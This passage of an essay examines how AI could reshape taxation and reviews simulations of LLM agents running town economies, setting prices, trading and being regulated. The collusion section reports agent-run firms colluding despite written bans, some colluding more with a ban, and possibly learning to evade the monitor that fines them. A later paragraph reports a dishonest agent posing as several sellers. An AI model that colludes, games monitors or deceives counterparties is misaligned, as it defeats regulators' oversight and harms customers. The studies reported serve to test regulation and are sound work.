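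Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds some encouragement in the fact that governments responded to earlier economic upheavals with the modern income tax and later the value added tax, though sometimes belatedly. But when governments introduced those taxes, they needed workers, and workers could strike.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

Norway can take 78% of the profit from its oil because the companies can't move the oil field. A data centre needs land, electricity and chips, but a company can build the next one in another country and move its profits even faster. In the example with growth, raising the tax on capital from 15% to 20% would raise no extra revenue if a quarter of the capital income went abroad in response. Dynan and colleagues warn that without international coordination, higher taxes on capital would raise less money and do more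 damage to growth. Consumption taxes are harder to escape because they apply where the customer lives. A tax on household subscriptions to an AI service would raise the same amount in France whether the model ran in Paris or Texas.

The other big difference is that in many oil states the government owns the oil and can spend the income without asking anybody, while AI companies are mostly private. They are closer to the Western oil companies before the 1970s, a period in which Andersen and Ross find no clear sign of a resource curse. A government that has to tax private companies still depends on somebody outside the state.

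The government would, however, depend on very few companies for its taxes. If five companies paid half of a country's taxes in equal shares, each could threaten to cut tax revenue by a tenth by leaving. The companies would then have the bargaining power that Kuwait's pearl merchants once had, and they might use it to keep their own taxes low. The American government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that a powerful state can still make such a company comply, but a small country that rents its AI from abroad has no such power over its supplier.

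Public ownership of the AI industry would make a country more like an oil state. A public fund that held a large part of the industry could give everyone an income, and Korinek and Lockwood include such funds among the measures to prepare in advance. But the fund would also give the government money that didn't depend on its citizens, and oil seems to have helped autocrats when it provided that kind of money. Giving shares directly to individuals would reduce this danger if later governments couldn't easily take them back.

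No oil state is a close precedent for a rich democracy that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work. Citizens of such a democracy would start with votes, courts and a free press, which most oil states lacked. A party that wanted to win an election would have good reason to promise them a share of the income. They would be best placed to secure that share before the money arrived and its owners organised to keep it. Alaskans voted to create their oil fund in November 1976, seven months before oil began to flow through the pipeline that made the state rich.

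## Simulated economies of AI agents

People made most of the decisions in the economies that governments have steered so far. Researchers have built small economies and markets in which language models work, trade and set prices, to see how the models would respond to a shock or a policy.

### A simulated town in Nepal

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a tourist district in the Nepali city of Pokhara. The simulation had 762 businesses at real locations. Each agent had cash and a bank balance and chose among 19 actions, such as buying food, working a shift or inviting another agent to talk. Some agents owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages. The software recorded every payment, so the researchers could follow money from tourists to businesses to workers.

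In some runs of the simulation, one tourist arrived every two hours, and in others, six arrived every hour. Over two simulated weeks, total business revenue was 4.62 times higher in the runs with more tourists. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and those businesses took in roughly three times as much on average.

In a real town, owners would probably respond to such a rush by raising prices or offering more pay to attract staff, who would spend their extra wages in other shops. In the simulation, owners changed about 0.3% of menu prices whether the town was quiet or busy. Total wages were only 3% higher when it was busy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%, and the businesses kept the rest.

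In another set of runs, 20 agents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees each from the government. Thirteen days later they had 96.7% of it left. Regmi and colleagues contrast this with studies in which people spent 20 to 50% of a windfall, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. One of those studies, of American tax rebates in 2001, measured spending over about three months. At 3.3% of the grant every thirteen days, the agents would have spent about 23% in three months, which is within the human range. Their extra spending was also too small to distinguish from zero, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the agents would spend less of a windfall than people do or just spend it more slowly.

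There may be a simpler reason why prices did not change. In a typical run, only about 18 of the agents' roughly 28,000 actions set a price. The menus also started with preset prices that stayed the same unless an owner changed them. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might be enough to pass the tourists' money on to workers, but they did not test this. The agents also responded poorly to plain feedback. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited the number of conversations, and they kept sending invitations after thousands of error messages explaining why.

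Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, while keeping the same town and starting conditions, lowered median wealth by 23% and made agents move between wealth groups 62% more often. Some of this may be because gpt-oss-20b was worse at carrying out economic actions, which failed more than twice as often. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, although only six pairs of runs tested this.

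Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and most comparisons rest on nine runs per condition in one town. Short runs can also make the distribution of wealth look frozen. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with their starting ranking, where 1 would mean that no agent had changed rank. The correlation was 0.83 after twelve weeks and 0.75 after twenty-six, though only one run lasted that long.

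### Taxes and bonuses

In *LLM Economist* (2025), a planner sets income tax rates for workers that are themselves language models. The workers' sensitivity to taxes changed whenever the rates did, so the best rate kept changing, much as the Lucas critique predicts. Outcomes were more stable when the workers periodically voted on who should be planner.

A planner could also test policies before choosing one. When Mi and colleagues let a language model test tax policies in their simulated economy, output was 8.9% higher than when the model chose without testing, and 10.3% higher under a pandemic-like shock. These gains were measured only in the simulation, where households imitate how real people behaved under past policies.

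Experiments on interest rates seem to be rarer. Researchers could run them in *AgentEconomist* (2026), a simulated economy of households, firms, a government and a bank. Language models make decisions in it such as how much to work and what to charge.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) found no gradual response to incentives in a game played by 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent repeatedly chose one of 16 positions. A private reward was highest at position 12, an authority paid a bonus at position 0, and agents also earned a little for being near each other. When the private reward peaked at 8.4 and the bonus was 18, all 20 agents settled at position 0 in every run. When the private reward was clearly larger, they gathered at or near position 12. When the two were close, chance decided which position the whole group chose. Central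 banks, by contrast, usually count on a gradual response, in which a small rate rise stops a few borrowers and a larger one stops more.

The game partly explains this, because all the agents faced the same payoffs and so the same choice made sense for each of them. Drivers respond gradually to a petrol tax partly because some live near a bus stop and others don't, and agents working for different owners would differ in similar ways. But if thousands of similar firms used the same model for the same job, a 9% tax might change nothing while a 10% tax changed the whole industry's behaviour. A cautious government that started at 5% would then learn almost nothing about the effect of 10%.

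### A model that nobody uses

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows how a regulator could have to reconsider its rules because of an AI model that nobody ends up using. The study uses records of about 80,000 games in which 13 language models divided up money, negotiated sales or tried to persuade buyers. The games varied in whether both sides had the same information, what messages they could send and how many rounds they could play.

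In the main example from Shapira and colleagues, Alice and Bob each choose a model to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the rules that make the result fairest. At first Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50, and the fairness score is a perfect 1.00. Alice then releases a new model, which either of them may use. Under the existing rules she would now use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that give a score of 0.990. Neither player wants the new model under those rules, but Alice earns 0.52 and Bob only 0.46. Alice gains from releasing the model because the regulator has to guard against its use, which Shapira and colleagues call the Poisoned Apple effect.

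They then simulated more than 50,000 releases by adding one of the 13 models to a group of the others. After 43 to 53% of these releases, the regulator's earlier rules were no longer the best available, though they could still be nearly as good. In the example, keeping the old rules would have made the fairness score only 0.014 worse. Alice's move worked because the regulator responded to such a small difference, so a regulator that changed its rules only for a large improvement would be harder to manipulate in this way. It would sometimes have to tolerate a slightly less fair market, which is the kind of drawback Brunnermeier accepts when he recommends blunt rules.

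Letting the regulator ban one model made the problem worse. Among releases that helped one player and hurt the other in bargaining games, the share that fitted the Poisoned Apple pattern rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator sometimes got a better score by banning a different model and changing the rules than by banning the new model and keeping the rules. This gave each release more ways to shift money between the players. The effect eventually shrank as the regulator was allowed to ban more models.

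The regulator in this study knows how every pair of models would play under every set of rules, which no real regulator does. No company in the study released a model to manipulate anyone. The results show that a developer could exploit a regulator that always chooses the highest-scoring rules, but not how often this would happen in a real market.

### Penalties for collusion

*Institutional AI* compares a written ban on collusion with enforcement. In its simulations, two firms run by AI agents repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, and they could collude by each taking over the market for one good. With no rule against this, 50% of the simulated markets ended in severe collusion. Adding a ban to the firms' instructions reduced that share only to 44%, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it. When software monitored the market and punished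 suspicious behaviour, 5.6% of markets ended in severe collusion.

Punishment began with a warning. Fines then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and a persistent offender could lose access to the market for several rounds. A firm that cares only about profit will stop colluding if

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance of punishment and S is its cost. If collusion earns an extra $100 a round and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the punishment has to cost at least $400.

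The result probably overstates how well the monitor worked. The monitor checked for firms that specialised in one good and for markets that one firm dominated, and the researchers used the same two measures to judge whether collusion had fallen. The firms may partly have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines. Their total profits did fall by 16%, but the fines caused some of that drop. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that firms could learn to game its fixed thresholds.

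*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies for collusion in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues had used, with DeepSeek-V3.1 setting the prices. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but often left them above the competitive level. Expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level. The strongest remedy was a third seller that chose its prices at random, which pushed prices below the competitive level. Garra calls the evidence preliminary. The competitive price is known in the simulation, but a court setting damages would have to estimate it. A government that wanted to add a competitor would have to find someone willing to run it, perhaps at a loss.

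*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices need different remedies depending on whether the agents have formed a cartel or misread their market. Fines could remove the gain from a cartel, but agents that have misread their market may need better training.

### Changing the agents themselves

Taxes, bans and fines change the conditions agents face, not the agents themselves. With AI agents, the developer can also retrain the model, and whoever deploys it can rewrite its instructions in a minute. A government can't retrain a human shopkeeper to stop her from panicking.

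In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five AI-run shops sold the same product to 50 customers for a simulated year. Each shop paid $1 per unit plus a small daily overhead, and each customer compared three shops and bought from the cheapest. Shops run by Gemini 3 Flash kept undercutting one another until they were selling at a loss, and 87% went bankrupt. The survivors then charged an average of $3.42. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt. None of the shops run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and they charged an average of $1.94.

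Karten and colleagues then told some shops never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. This worked when each customer looked at only one shop. When customers compared three, bankruptcies among Gemini shops fell to 7% only when all five shops had the instruction. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of shops failed with every model, even when every shop had the instruction.

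Training worked better. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score, to teach a small open model (Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters) to keep the market stable. By the end of training, 68% of the untrained shops competing with it survived, up from none at the start. But those competitors were fixed copies of the original model, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if they learned to exploit a rival that doesn't cut its prices.

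Prices in the stabilised market settled near $2 for a product that cost $1, and the shops kept them there by declining to match price cuts. That is better for customers than paying $3.42 to the last surviving shop, but a competition authority would probably suspect collusion if it found an instruction not to match price cuts in the software of five petrol stations. Before anyone can train a model to prevent excessive competition, someone has to decide how much is excessive.

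In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used instructions to AI traders to change the size of a bubble. In each of their basic markets, 20 AI traders bought and sold a share for 20 rounds. The share paid an average of 0.70 a round and cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.70/0.05 = 14 throughout. The traders knew this, yet the price in the comparison markets averaged about 17. During bubbles, the traders' written plans often described buying an overpriced share to sell it to someone else later.

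Instructions encouraging every trader to follow price trends raised the average to 22.3. With instructions to pay less attention to trends and more to the share's underlying value, it was 15.4. An instruction not to assume that recent price changes would continue brought it down to 14.7. (The paper describes these figures as scores for the traders' reasoning, but those scores run from 0 to 1, so the figures are almost certainly prices.) About half of the 20 calming instructions that Ouyang and Sui tried had no clear effect.

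The choice of model mattered more than most of these instructions. When every trader was DeepSeek V3, the price typically stayed within 0.04 of the true value. When every trader was Llama 3.1, it was typically off by about 11. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading agents. Their experiment made this unusually easy, because every trader could calculate the correct price. In December 2026, nobody knows what a share in an AI company is really worth. If a regulator told every agent to trust the same estimate of value and the estimate was wrong, all the agents would make the same mistake.

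### What the experiments can show

These simulations are poor evidence about how people behave. The survey *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that most existing systems are fairly basic, and that few have validated mechanisms or stay in line with real data as they run.

These simulations are better evidence about AI agents than about people. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should study groups of agents not only as imitations of human society. The failure of the agents in the Nepali town to change prices is a defect in the simulation if they stand in for human restaurant owners. But it also suggests that if a restaurant owner in Pokhara hands her pricing to the same model with the same instructions, the model may fail to change her prices too.

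Even then, she would probably notice that every table was full and tell the agent to charge more. Competition would also favour restaurants with better agents, and nobody's real savings are at stake in a simulation. But one experiment with real goods suggests that owners don't always notice when their agents do badly. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Project Deal, in which Claude models spent a week buying and selling belongings for 69 Anthropic employees and closed 186 deals. Employees whose agents ran on stronger models got better deals, and those with weaker agents did not realise they were doing worse.

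Regulators can usually learn more from a rule that fails in these simulations than from one that succeeds. If a written ban doesn't stop two firms from colluding in a simple market, regulators have little reason to rely on one in a complicated market where collusion is harder to see. But a fine that works for a few dozen rounds might not work for years, because real firms could change their agents, hire lawyers and look for gaps in the rule. Regulators could still use simulations to reject bad rules cheaply before trying the rest on a small part of a real market.

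### Who would change the agents

The developer of a widely used model is in the best position to change how agents behave, because one update could reach every business that uses the model within days. With the same power, a private company could influence prices across an industry, by accident or to its own advantage. Developers also risk losing customers if they make their agents more cautious. A fund whose agent refuses to buy into a bubble earns less than its competitors while the bubble lasts, and it may switch to a model that will buy.

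The fund could write the calming instruction itself, but it would face the same loss, so instructions of this kind need a rule that covers every trader. Instructions that help whoever adopts them don't need one. Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest agent posed as several sellers. Telling buyers' agents to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's reputation cut the dishonest seller's share of revenue by about 30%. Any car buyer would want that instruction, so a government would only have to make it easy to find.

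If a regulator required a particular instruction, it would have to check that the agents followed it. Reading the text wouldn't be enough, because a firm could add a second instruction that weakens the first, and the shops in *Agent Bazaar* went bankrupt even though they had been given the right instructions. As with pricing software, the regulator would have to test each firm's set-up. A stock exchange could refuse orders from agents that had not passed the test. Policing millions of shopping agents would be much harder, especially those running on downloaded models that anyone can retrain.

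A government could also misuse this power. After instructing every savings agent to avoid bubbles, it could instruct them to favour its own bonds, and savers who never read their agents' instructions would not know that anything had changed. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the government to publish every mandatory instruction and allowing savers to challenge it in court.
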